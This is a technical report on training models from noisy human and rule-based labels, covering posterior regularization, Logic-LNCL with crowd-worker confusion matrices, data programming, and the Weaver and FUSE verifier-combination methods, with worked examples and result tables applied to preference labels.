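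| Parser | Links as labels | PR | Links as labels, with rules | PR, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, Bulgarian | 63.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 77.5 |
| Discriminative, Spanish | 67.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 72.3 |
| Generative, Bulgarian | 66.5 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Generative, Spanish | 68.2 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 72.8 |

With one exception, PR was more accurate than the baseline, by 1.3 to 3.1 points without the extra rules. The exception was the generative parser with a longer list of seven Bulgarian rules, which scored 70.8% with PR and 71.0% with the baseline. Without any copied links, the generative model reached at most 55.4% in Bulgarian and 41.7% in Spanish. Small changes in the starting point or the training sample also altered its accuracy drastically.

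However, using the copied links without extra rules, the discriminative Bulgarian parser performed only about as well as one trained on 10 hand-parsed sentences. Two rules raised the equivalent number of sentences to between 60 and 70, and seven rules raised it to more than 140.

These rules mostly described how linguists had annotated the test data. The Bulgarian annotators made the particle "da" the parent of the verb that follows it and auxiliary verbs the parents of main verbs, while the Spanish annotation made main verbs the parents of auxiliaries. A copied link could therefore be a reasonable analysis and still count as an error. For the discriminative Bulgarian parser, PR added 3.1 points to the baseline, and the two rules added another 10.6. Much of the apparent noise came from different annotation standards, which even an accurate estimate of the error rate would not have fixed.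 Preference labels have the same problem when raters and checks apply different criteria.

The 90% bound is also much higher than the 72% and 64% agreement the researchers had measured. Filtering may explain part of the gap, since they removed sentence fragments and unlikely word matches, such as a noun paired with a verb. But they also chose the bound in a way that rewards agreement with the noisy labels, whether or not the labels are right. They trained parsers with different bounds on half of the translated text and kept the bound whose parser preserved the most copied links in the other half. A developer who chose a bound for preference labels this way could easily overestimate the raters' accuracy.

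### When PR can correct a human label

PR enters trusted human labels into the log-likelihood L(θ) as known facts and applies the projection only to unlabelled sentences, so the constraints leave the human labels unchanged, as in CoDL. If an annotator has tagged no word in a sentence as a verb, the verb rule can still influence the trained model's prediction for that sentence, because all sentences share the same parameters. However, the human label keeps pulling the model towards the annotator's answer.

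If the constraints are so tight that Q contains a single labelling, the KL term becomes the ordinary loss for a trusted label. A trusted label is thus a constraint that allows no error, and PR can correct a human label only if the developer allows for the label being wrong. To do this, the developer moves the label out of the likelihood and treats it as fallible evidence about a hidden true preference. Ganchev and colleagues did this with links that a program had copied, but not with human labels.

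Suppose a developer has ten preference labels and a model of the true preferences. The model gives seven of the labels a 90% chance of being right and the other three a 10% chance, because a reliable check contradicts those three. The expected number of correct labels is therefore 6.6. The developer then adds the constraint that, on average, at least a stated share of the ten labels is right.

| Stated share of correct labels | Probability that each contested label is right |
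|---|---|
| No constraint | 10% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 68% |

With a bound of 80%, the contested labels are still more likely wrong than right, so training leans towards reversing them. Raising the bound to 90% makes training lean towards keeping them, even with the same check and labels. The bound determines how much weight the raters get relative to the check, so a developer needs good evidence for the value they choose, such as a sample of labels that experts have reviewed.

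It also matters that the bound applies to the ten labels as a group, because an accuracy rate can reveal which labels are probably wrong only if some labels can fall below it. If each label separately had to have at least an 80% chance of being right, all three contested labels would rise to 80% and the developer would keep every one. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, similarly note that a model that matched the overall class proportions on every example would assign all of them to the most common class.

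Constraints can also do harm without changing any trusted labels. In another experiment, Ganchev and colleagues trained two models to find noun phrases, one using each word itself and the other using its neighbours, and required them to agree on unlabelled text. With 10 labelled sentences, the constraint raised the F1 score from 73.2 for a single model to 78.2. With 200 it made no difference, and with 500 it lowered the score from 91.3 to 90.6.

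### What PR approximates

Around 2009, several groups developed methods that resemble PR. Ganchev and colleagues showed that these methods, including CoDL, can all be seen as approximations to one Bayesian model, introduced in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009).

In that model, a constraint is a measurement. The designer has observed a value b, such as the number of verbs in a text, which may differ from the true count φ. A noise model p_N(b|φ) gives the probability of observing b when the true count is φ. An ordinary label is also a measurement, of the answer for a single example, so the model can treat labels and rules the same way. A preference label from an unreliable rater is a very noisy measurement, and a check may be a less noisy one.

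Averaging over every possible labelling of the whole dataset, as the exact calculation requires, is usually impossible, so each of the other methods simplifies it. The table shows what each one adds to the log-likelihood and how it would treat the three-word sentence under a strict version of the verb rule.

| Method | Term added to the log-likelihood | Verb probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | log E_p[ p_N(b \| φ) ] | 0.40, 0.60, 0.20 |
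| Generalized expectation | log p_N(b \| E_p[φ]) | Depend on the model's parameters |
| PR | max over q of log p_N(b \| E_q[φ]) − KL(q ‖ p) | 0.34, 0.47, 0.19 |
| CoDL | max over y of log p_N(b \| φ(y)) + log p(y\|x) | 0, 1, 0 |

Generalized expectation (GE) compares the measurement with the model's average count instead of with the count in each possible labelling. The two comparisons are the same if the model is certain of one labelling. Otherwise, they can differ. For example, GE cannot distinguish a sentence that certainly has one verb from a sentence that is equally likely to have none or two.

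PR makes the same simplification and also introduces the separate distribution q. GE has to change the model's parameters until the model satisfies the constraint, while PR first adjusts q and then fits the model to it. CoDL goes further by putting all the probability on a single labelling. In the example, it makes the second word the only verb, because that is the most probable tagging that obeys the rule.

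Samdani and colleagues cover the range between PR and CoDL by varying how strongly training favours a single labelling. They multiply one part of the KL divergence by a number γ, which is 1 for PR. Setting γ to 0.5 in the verb example gives probabilities of about 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09. The expected number of verbs is still one, but more of the probability goes to the most likely candidate.

Liang and colleagues could not compute their full model either, and their practical algorithm maximizes essentially the PR objective. They tested it on the Craigslist apartment advertisements, combining labelled advertisements with statements about how often 33 words belonged to their most common field. With 100 labelled advertisements, the algorithm reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for CoDL and 80.5% for GE. With only 10, it reached 71.4% and trailed both by more than three points. The methods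 used different models and features, so we can't tell from these results which way of handling constraints is best. The experiments also didn't test whether a noisy measurement could correct a wrong label.

Bellare and colleagues, who derived the PR objective differently, compared PR with GE more directly. They first tested both methods on document classification without labelled documents, using hints such as the word "puck" indicating hockey. PR was significantly better in three of the ten combinations of datasets and hints, and GE was significantly better in two.

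Their second test used 200 unlabelled apartment advertisements and hints about individual words. With the same hints, GE labelled 66.6% of words correctly and PR 61.2%. This may be partly because GE uses the covariance between each model feature and each constraint, which lets a hint about one word influence the labels of more distant words but makes training slower. The time per word grows with the cube of the number of fields for GE and with the square for PR, so with 11 fields GE takes roughly 11 times as long.

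Bellare and colleagues then added a constraint that 90% of words should have the same label as the word before, which raised PR's accuracy to 68.1%. The same constraint would have increased GE's training time by another factor of about 11, which they considered impractical. PR therefore ended up more accurate than GE only because it was fast enough to use the extra constraint.

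## Logic rules applied to disagreeing crowd workers

Posterior regularization can correct a human label only if the developer treats that label as fallible. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, using labels from paid online workers who often disagreed. Their method, Logic-LNCL, estimates how reliable each worker is and applies logic rules to the estimated true labels. A rule can therefore override the workers on one sentence and change how much each worker counts on all the others.

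### Training a neural network on rules

The treatment of rules comes from *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* by Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), who trained a network to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Their rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B, so "The plot is thin, but the cast is wonderful" should be positive.

The rule does not contain the answer. The network itself judges clause B, and its judgment gives each possible label y a truth value v(y) between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues then adjust the network's prediction p(y|x) for the whole sentence:

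q(y) ∝ p(y|x) · exp( −Cλ(1 − v(y)) ).

Here λ is the designer's confidence in the rule, and C sets the overall strength of the rules. This is the projection step of PR with a penalty on violations. Hu and colleagues set the target truth value to 1, which a prediction almost never reaches. The multiplier therefore equals the cap set by the penalty, and there is no need for PR's usual search for it.

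The network then trains on a mixture of the human label and the adjusted prediction. The human label starts with nearly all the weight and loses 5% of its remaining weight in each pass through the data (an epoch), which leaves it with 36% by epoch 20. If the label is "positive" and the adjusted prediction gives "positive" only a 10% chance, the training target for "positive" at epoch 20 is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.10 = 0.42, which leans towards "negative". Ganchev and colleagues had applied their constraints only to unlabelled text, but Hu and colleagues found it crucial to apply the rule to the labelled sentences too.

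Hu and colleagues reported that the rule raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.8%, and to 89.3% when they also used it to adjust predictions on new sentences. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, suspected that chance had affected these figures, because accuracy varied by several points depending on the network's random starting values. They repeated the experiment from 100 random starts and averaged the results.

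| Use of the rule | All test sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Training only | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| New sentences only | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Both | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Nearly all of the gain came from applying the rule to the network's output. CoDL showed the same pattern when it had 300 labelled citations. One likely reason is that the human labels were mostly right, so the rule had little to correct during training. When Krishna and colleagues asked nine new workers to score 447 of the test sentences, the average score contradicted the original label for only 15 of them.

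A better language model also made the rule almost redundant. With word representations from ELMo, a model pre-trained on a large amount of ordinary text, the network reached 88.89% without the rule and 88.96% with it. ELMo had evidently learned from that text how "but" works. A check that looks up a date is less likely to become redundant, because the wording of a response does not reveal whether its date is right.

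### A confusion matrix for each worker

Chen and colleagues modeled the workers using a method that Dawid and Skene introduced in the 1970s. It gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the worker is to give each label for each possible true label. An ideal worker's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). The two-rater example at the start of this report used a simpler version, with one accuracy figure per rater.

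A matrix can represent habits that a single figure hides. Here is an invented worker who calls too many sentences positive:

| True label | Worker answers "positive" | Worker answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 0.40 | 0.60 |

When this worker answers "positive", the odds that the sentence is positive rise by a factor of 0.95/0.40 = 2.4, while a "negative" answer raises the odds that it is negative by a factor of 0.60/0.05 = 12. Describing the worker with a single accuracy of about 78% would give both answers the same factor, 3.4. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, point out that a single figure also overstates the reliability of a worker who always picks the most common label. For preference labels, a similar matrix could record how often a rater picks the longer response when the shorter one is better.

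In *Deep Learning from Crowds*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) describe how to estimate these matrices together with a neural classifier, using expectation-maximization. Because most workers label only a small part of the data, Rodrigues and Pereira recommend a statistical prior to prevent extreme estimates for workers with very few labels. Chen and colleagues' update does not include such a prior.

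### The training loop

Logic-LNCL starts from the majority vote on each sentence and then repeats five steps:

1. Train the classifier on the current estimates of the true labels, q_f.
2. Re-estimate each worker's matrix from the same q_f. To find how often a worker answers "negative" when the truth is "positive", add up q_f(positive) over the sentences the worker called negative, and divide by the sum of q_f(positive) over all the sentences the worker labelled.
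3. Combine the classifier's prediction with the workers' labels: q_a(t) ∝ p(t|x) × the probability of each worker's label if t is the true label.
4. Adjust the result for the rules: q_b(t) ∝ q_a(t) · exp( −Cw(1 − v(t)) ), where w is the weight of a rule. With several rules, their penalties add up.
5. Mix the two: q_f = (1 − k) q_a + k q_b.

Suppose three workers label the sentence about the thin plot and the wonderful cast, and each is right 80% of the time on both positive and negative sentences. Two answer "negative", one answers "positive", and the classifier is undecided about the whole sentence, so the probability of "positive" in q_a is 0.20. The classifier gives the clause about the cast a 90% chance of being positive, so v is 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". With C = 5 and w = 1, the values Chen and colleagues used for this rule, the odds of "positive" are multiplied by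 e^(5 × 0.8), or about 55, and its probability in q_b is 0.93.

The mixing weight k determines how soon this affects training. In the sentiment experiment, k was 1 − 0.94^t in epoch t, which is 0.46 at epoch 10 and 0.71 at epoch 20. If nothing else changed, the training label would be 0.54 positive at epoch 10 and 0.72 at epoch 20, so the rule would have overridden a two-to-one vote.

It would also have lowered the estimated reliability of the two workers in the majority. Without the rule, each would get credit for 0.80 of a correct answer on this sentence, but with the rule at epoch 20, each gets 0.28. Their matrices apply to everything they labelled, so the rule also reduces their influence on sentences that do not contain "but". Logic-LNCL therefore overrides labels and reweights workers in the same loop.

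Ganchev and colleagues could weaken their constraints with a factor α, and k does the same here. But k changes from epoch to epoch, and the truth values change as the classifier learns, so the guarantee that PR never lowers its objective does not cover the whole loop.

### Accuracy on sentiment and named entities

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the sentiment data, 203 workers gave 27,747 labels to 4,999 sentences from film reviews. The only rule applied to these sentences was the one about "but".

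The entity data consist of 5,985 news sentences in which 47 workers marked the names of people, places, organizations and other entities. The workers' F1 scores ranged from 17.6 to 89.1. Each word gets a tag, such as B-ORG for the first word of an organization's name, I-ORG for a later word in the name, or O for a word outside any name. The rules restrict which tags can follow which. For example, I-ORG can follow only B-ORG or I-ORG. Hu and colleagues had treated such rules as hard constraints, whereas Chen and colleagues gave them finite weights.

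The table shows accuracy for sentiment, averaged over 50 runs, and F1 for entities, averaged over 30. "Training labels" compares the inferred labels with the true ones, which the method did not have. The second row is AggNet, an earlier method that uses the same worker model without rules.

| Method | Sentiment, training labels | Sentiment, new sentences | Entities, training labels | Entities, new sentences |
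|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.58 | 78.08 | 67.27 | 53.89 |
| Worker matrices, no rules | 91.63 | 78.47 | 75.04 | 60.09 |
| Logic-LNCL, rules in training only | 91.82 | 78.85 | 79.14 | 62.69 |
| Logic-LNCL, rules also on new sentences | 91.82 | 79.22 | 79.14 | 64.06 |
| Classifier trained on true labels | 100 | 79.26 | 100 | 72.98 |

When Chen and colleagues removed the rules from their system, they got the same sentiment figures as AggNet and nearly the same entity figures (75.28 and 60.11). The differences between those results and Logic-LNCL's therefore come from the rules.

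Rodrigues and Pereira's "crowd layer", a different method that uses no rules and learns each worker's habits inside the network, came closer on new text. It scored 76.70 on the training labels and 62.19 on new entity sentences, half a point below Logic-LNCL when Logic-LNCL doesn't apply its rules to the new sentences. But the crowd layer needed five epochs of preliminary training on majority-vote labels. With only one, its score on new sentences fell to 48.19.

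Chen and colleagues used 3,000 correctly labelled sentences for sentiment and 2,000 for entities to choose C and k and to decide when to stop training. Developers seldom have that many trusted preference labels. Those who do could use them to measure directly how often a check is right.

### Why the gains differ

On the sentiment training labels, the rule improved accuracy by 0.19 points, or about ten of 4,999 sentences. The gain is statistically significant across runs, which rules out chance variation in training but does not show that it would hold for a different set of sentences.

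The rule had little room to improve the labels. Each sentence had between five and six labels on average, and weighting the workers by reliability had already raised accuracy by three points over majority vote. According to Hu and colleagues, about 15% of sentences in this kind of film-review data contain "but", so the rule could directly affect only about 750 of the training sentences. The rule also relied on a classifier that was less accurate than the workers' combined labels. The classifier got about 79% of new sentences right, while the combined labels were right on almost 92% of the training sentences.

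Applying the rule to new sentences helped more. Chen and colleagues took a classifier trained on majority-vote labels and used the rule only to adjust its predictions, which raised accuracy from 78.08% to 78.83%. This 0.75-point gain is as large as Logic-LNCL's gain over its own version without rules. It also agrees with Krishna and colleagues' finding that the rule helps mainly when applied to the model's output.

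The entity rules, by contrast, apply to every word, and combining workers' tags one word at a time often breaks them. Suppose three workers mark "the Bank of England". One starts the organization at "Bank", another wrongly starts it at "the", and the third marks only "England", as a place. The votes on "Bank" are then B-ORG, I-ORG and O, while "of" and "England" each get two votes for I-ORG. If the tie on "Bank" goes to O, the name has no beginning tag, and the strict scoring used here counts it as wrong. The transition rules favour breaking the tie with B-ORG instead.

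The scores are consistent with this explanation. Compared with AggNet, Logic-LNCL raised precision on the training labels from 77.2 to 84.9, but recall only from 73.0 to 74.1. It mostly repaired or removed malformed names rather than finding names the workers had missed.

A model that treats the tags as a sequence can achieve part of this gain without separate rules. Simpson and Gurevych let each worker's matrix depend on the worker's previous tag and gave forbidden sequences almost no prior probability. On the same crowd data, their model reached an F1 of 77.4, compared with 74.4 for ordinary matrices. That score is more than halfway from Chen and colleagues' result without rules to their result with them, although the two systems differ in other respects.

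The entity experiment is the better evidence that rules can help during training. When Chen and colleagues used the rules only in training, they kept about two-thirds of the improvement on new sentences. Hu and colleagues had found a much smaller share on an entity task with expert labels, where training with the transition rules raised F1 from 89.55 to 89.80, and applying them to new sentences as well raised it to 91.11. Chen and colleagues' noisy labels contained errors that the rules could correct before the classifier learned from them.

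But the benefit depended on also estimating the workers' reliability. When Chen and colleagues combined the same entity rules with majority-vote labels, F1 fell from 67.27 to 61.63 on the training labels and from 53.89 to 47.66 on new sentences. They attribute this to the fixed vote, which the method could not refine during training. Majority vote also misses many names, and a rule can resolve a partly marked name by deleting it.

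### One pair, several raters and a check

Developers can use the same worker model for preference labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, did so without rules, on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. In their model, the true outcome could be that A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. They measured each rater's reliability as the mean of the matrix's diagonal, which averaged 0.646 across MultiPref's 227 raters and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. Most raters with estimates below 0.4 had judged very few pairs, the problem that Rodrigues and Pereira's prior addresses. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so they had to treat each label's position in the record as if it were a rater.

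The method classified 29% of pairs in MultiPref as ties, instead of 12%, and left them out of training. It also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. For one Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate on a benchmark of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but for a Qwen model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Without a check, the method cannot detect an error that most raters share.

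The following illustration adds a check to this model. Each rater is right 70% of the time and prefers response A. The check fails A and passes B, so v is 0 for A and 1 for B. Nothing else favours either response, and the rule-adjusted estimate q_b is used without mixing. If n raters prefer A, the odds that A is better are

(0.7 / 0.3)^n × e^(−Cw).

A check that is right with probability r, and errs independently of the raters, should multiply the odds of B by r/(1 − r). The weight that matches it is therefore

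Cw = ln( r / (1 − r) ).

Chang and colleagues used the same conversion when they set CoDL's penalties from the share of words that broke a rule. A check that is 90% reliable should get a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. A weight of 5 implies that the check is 99.3% reliable, whether or not the developer intended this.

The table gives the probability that A is better. In the last column, a hard bound replaces the penalty and limits the expected violation on this pair to 10%.

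| Raters who prefer A | No check | Weight ln 9 | Weight 5 | Hard bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

With a weight of ln 9, the check outweighs one rater but not three who agree. With a weight of 5, it takes six raters to outweigh it. Under the hard bound, no number of raters can outweigh it. To meet the bound, the algorithm divides the odds of A by 21 when one rater prefers A, by 114 when three do, and by about 43,000 when ten do. A hard bound makes sense for a condition that a response must meet regardless of raters' preferences, but not for a check that is sometimes wrong. A bound on the average over many pairs would be less rigid.

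A rule's strength depends on its truth values as well as its weight, C. If the classifier gives clause B an 80% chance of being positive, the formula that Chen and colleagues used multiplies the odds of "positive" by e^(5 × 0.6) = 20, which would be right if the clause were 95% reliable. If the classifier's 80% is accurate, the factor should be 4, which corresponds to a C of about 2.3. Hu and colleagues used a larger C of 6, but they defined the truth values in a way that halves the difference between the labels, so the factor is only 6.

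Krishna and colleagues found evidence that a strong rule can do harm where people agree. They used their nine workers' scores to remove ambiguous "A but B" sentences from the test in stages. The benefit of imposing the rule on the output shrank at each stage, and once only the clearest sentences remained, the rule reduced average accuracy. Their network did not use the workers' scores. A method that combined those scores with a realistically weighted rule could have let them override the rule on the clearest sentences.

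Raters' agreement should count this much only if their errors are independent. Simpson and Gurevych call independence a strong assumption, but note that correlated errors usually do not change which label is most probable. They do in this example. If the same confidently worded paragraph misled all three raters, the probability of A should be near 0.21 instead of 0.59, and the model would keep a label it should override.

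### When a wrong rule discredits good raters

Chen and colleagues also tested deliberately poor rules. For sentiment, they replaced "but" with "however", a weaker sign of a change in sentiment. Accuracy was still slightly higher than without rules, at 91.72% on the training labels and 78.79% on new sentences. For entities, they allowed each tag only one kind of predecessor, so I-ORG could follow B-ORG but not another I-ORG, which ruled out every organization name of three or more words.

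| Entity rules | Training labels | New sentences, rules in training only | New sentences, rules also applied there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.28 | 60.11 | – |
| Correct | 79.14 | 62.69 | 64.06 |
| Wrong | 75.07 | 50.71 | 1.23 |

The wrong rules hardly changed the quality of the training labels, probably because the workers' tags still contributed to them. In this experiment k never went above 0.8, so at least a fifth of every training label came from q_a, which the rules do not adjust directly. New sentences have no worker labels to offset the rules, and the score on them fell almost to zero. A developer who checked only the corrected training labels would have missed most of the damage.

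This test does not measure how the wrong rules affected the workers' estimated reliability, but the update in step 2 implies that such rules can distort it. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 preference pairs. A check covers 20 of the pairs and, because it uses an outdated table, favours the worse response in all 20. The training mixture gives the check's choice a 90% probability on those pairs. For simplicity, assume that the model already gives the right answer for the other 80.

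The careful rater is right on 90% of the pairs in both groups. This earns 72 points on the 80 pairs and 3.6 on the other 20, where the 18 correct choices earn 0.1 each and the two mistakes earn 0.9 each. The careless rater is right on 70% of the 80 pairs, which earns 56 points. On the other 20, this rater's choice matches the check's result every time, because the check encodes the same outdated belief the rater holds, and this earns 18 points.

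| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 90% | 76% |
| Careless rater | 56% | 74% |

The model now gives almost equal weight to the two raters. On pairs that the check does not cover, a label from the careful rater should multiply the odds by 9, but it multiplies them by only 3.1. In the next round, the careful rater's labels also count for less against the check on the 20 pairs where the check is wrong.

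Companies face a similar risk when they test raters with golden questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises using only questions whose answers are certain enough, because competent people may disagree on the others. A rule in Logic-LNCL in effect makes every item it covers a golden question, even when the rule is wrong about that item.

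A developer could reduce this risk by re-estimating the raters from q_a instead of the mixture. A check could then still override a label without directly lowering the rater's score. It would still affect the score indirectly, because q_a includes the prediction of a classifier trained on the check's corrections. However, a reliable check would also be less useful for identifying careless raters.

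## Estimating the reliability of each judge without correct answers

Logic-LNCL estimates how reliable each crowd worker is, but the developer still has to set the weight of each rule by hand. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa et al., 2016) treats both rules and people as voters and estimates each voter's accuracy from how often the voters agree. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that applies this idea to models that judge other models' answers. If it also worked for preference labels, a developer could learn how far to trust each rater and each check without paying experts for correct labels. But the method depends on the voters making their mistakes independently.

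### Rules that vote or abstain

One of Ratner and colleagues' examples is a program that searches scientific papers for sentences stating that a gene causes a disease. The user writes short programs called labelling functions instead of labelling the sentences directly. Each function votes +1 if it finds a causal claim, −1 if it finds none, and 0 if it abstains. A function that looks up the gene and disease in a database of known relations is usually right but covers few sentences, while one that relies on the wording covers many more but makes more mistakes. A human annotator's labels can serve as another labelling function.

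In the simplest model, function i votes with probability βᵢ and is right with probability αᵢ when it does. If both true labels are equally common and the functions err independently, the probability of a set of votes together with a true label y is

P(votes, y) = ½ × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

where fᵢ is βᵢαᵢ for a correct vote, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) for a wrong one, and 1 − βᵢ for an abstention. Nobody observes y, so training adds up the probabilities for y = +1 and y = −1 and looks for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable. An abstention has the same probability under either label, so it does not affect which label looks more likely.

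The final classifier then trains on the resulting probabilities, as in PR. Ratner and colleagues proved that, when the model's assumptions hold, the error shrinks as fast with more unlabelled examples as it does with more labelled examples in ordinary training. On three text-extraction tasks, their method raised F1 by an average of 2.34 points over labels made by matching text to a database. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a general tool, and models trained with it came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

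### Accuracy from agreement

Votes alone can reveal who is right. Sala, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data*, used a calculation that explains how, as part of a system for labelling video. In the simplest case, three voters each vote +1 or −1 on every example, the two true labels are equally common, and each voter is equally accurate on both.

Let λ₁ be the first voter's vote and y the true label. The product λ₁y is +1 when the voter is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

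a₁ = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 0 for a voter who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. We cannot compute a₁ directly because y is unknown. But y² is always 1, so λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁y)(λ₂y), and y drops out. If the two voters err independently, the average of this product is a₁a₂. We can also compute this average from the votes, as c₁₂ = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. Three voters give three equations:

c₁₂ = a₁a₂, c₁₃ = a₁a₃, c₂₃ = a₂a₃.

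Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃. Suppose we observe these agreement rates:

| Voters | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Then a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so voter 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for voter 2 and 70% for voter 3.

The square root could also be negative. Voters who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates, so Sala and colleagues assume the voters are better than chance on average.

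Voters close to chance cause a different problem. If voter 3 were right 52% of the time, c₁₃ would be 0.032 and c₂₃ would be 0.024. With 1,000 examples, sampling noise alone would shift each figure by about 0.03, so their ratio could be almost anything. Discarding such a voter is safer than estimating its accuracy.

Once the accuracies are known, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by accuracy / (1 − accuracy). This factor is 9 for voter 1, 4 for voter 2, and 2.3 for voter 3. If voter 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds are 9 to 9.3, almost even, although a majority vote would pick the other two voters' answer.

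### How Weaver combines its judges

Weaver chooses among many answers to the same question. In the main experiment, the language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and up to 33 other models judged every answer. Some of these judges were reward models, and others were language models prompted to say whether the answer was correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call both kinds verifiers. Weaver works as follows:

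1. **Turn scores into votes.** Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then counts scores above a threshold as votes that the answer is correct. A small set of labelled questions determines the threshold.
2. **Discard poor verifiers.** If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, Weaver drops any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them. If correct answers are rarer than that, it drops only verifiers that accept more than 80%, and if they are more common, only those that accept less than 20%.
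3. **Estimate accuracies.** Each verifier gets two figures, one for how often it accepts correct answers and one for how often it rejects wrong ones. Weaver searches for the figures that best reproduce how often each verifier accepts an answer and how often each pair of verifiers votes the same way.
4. **Combine the votes.** Weaver multiplies the odds for each vote, as in the three-voter example, and returns the answer most likely to be correct.

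Weaver chose a correct answer for 85.2% of questions on average across four benchmarks when it dropped verifiers that accepted almost everything or almost nothing, compared with 79.4% when it kept them.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by difficulty and estimating separate accuracies for each group. This makes sense because verifiers that all struggle with the same hard questions are not independent. Suppose three verifiers are each right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Their true accuracy is 75%, but each pair agrees on 70.5% of answers, more than the 62.5% expected from independent verifiers, so the formula gives an accuracy of 82%.

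Grouping questions by difficulty had mixed results. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the best combination of groups and thresholds raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8%. For answers from the 70B model, the best combination added only one point, and splitting questions into five groups with the threshold fixed beforehand lowered the average from 85.8% to 79.3%. The experiment measured difficulty by the true share of correct answers to each question, which a developer without correct answers would not know.

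### What the estimated weights add

The four benchmarks cover mathematics (MATH500), difficult science questions (GPQA), and college-level and professional knowledge (MMLU College and MMLU Pro). Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average of 87.7% for Weaver, compared with 68.4% for the model's first answer and 72.2% for its most common answer. Choosing answers by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%. Even a perfect selector would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was correct.

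In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver's code and found errors in the published tables. On GPQA, Weaver scored 66.4% instead of 72.1%, which lowers its average to 86.2%. They also tested a stronger baseline that gives every available verifier equal weight. The table shows their results averaged over the same four benchmarks.

| Method | Questions with labels | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
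|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | None | 68.4 | 47.2 |
| Most common answer | None | 72.1 | 57.3 |
| All verifiers, equal weights | None | 83.0 | 65.5 |
| Weaver | 5% | 86.2 | 68.7 |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 87.6 | 67.4 |
| FUSE | None | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| Perfect selection | All | 91.9 | 97.4 |

Most of Weaver's improvement over the first answer comes from consulting many different verifiers. Weighting the verifiers by their estimated accuracies adds about three points over weighting them equally. Logistic regression, which learns the weights directly from labelled answers, did better than Weaver on the larger model's answers and worse on the smaller model's.

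Weaver still needs some correct answers to set thresholds and to estimate what share of answers is correct. In one test, it averaged 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%, and more labels brought no further gain. One percent of a benchmark is only five to ten questions, but each comes with 100 labelled answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had also excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, which also requires labels.

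### Estimating accuracy with no labels at all

Lee and colleagues' method, FUSE, needs no correct answers. It can also estimate each verifier's accuracy separately for every question, using only the 50 or 100 answers to that question. This helps when the questions are varied. In a test that mixed five benchmarks, FUSE beat Weaver by 4.3 points on the 8B model's answers when Weaver had labels from all five, and by 6.8 points when all its labels came from GPQA.

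The main change in FUSE is a weaker independence assumption. Weaver's combination step assumes that all the verifiers err independently, while FUSE assumes only that any three do, and tries to make this closer to true. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method that shares Weaver's assumption, and it did worse than equal weighting in seven of ten settings.

FUSE does this by choosing the thresholds that turn scores into votes. For each set of three verifiers, it divides a measure of how all three vary together by the covariance of two of them. If the verifiers are independent given the true answer, this ratio depends only on the remaining verifier and is the same whichever pair it joins. FUSE therefore picks thresholds that make each verifier's ratios as equal as possible. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracies, uses each set of three to calculate the probability that an answer is correct,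 and averages these probabilities over all the sets. Finally, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the averages from the verifiers' original scores.

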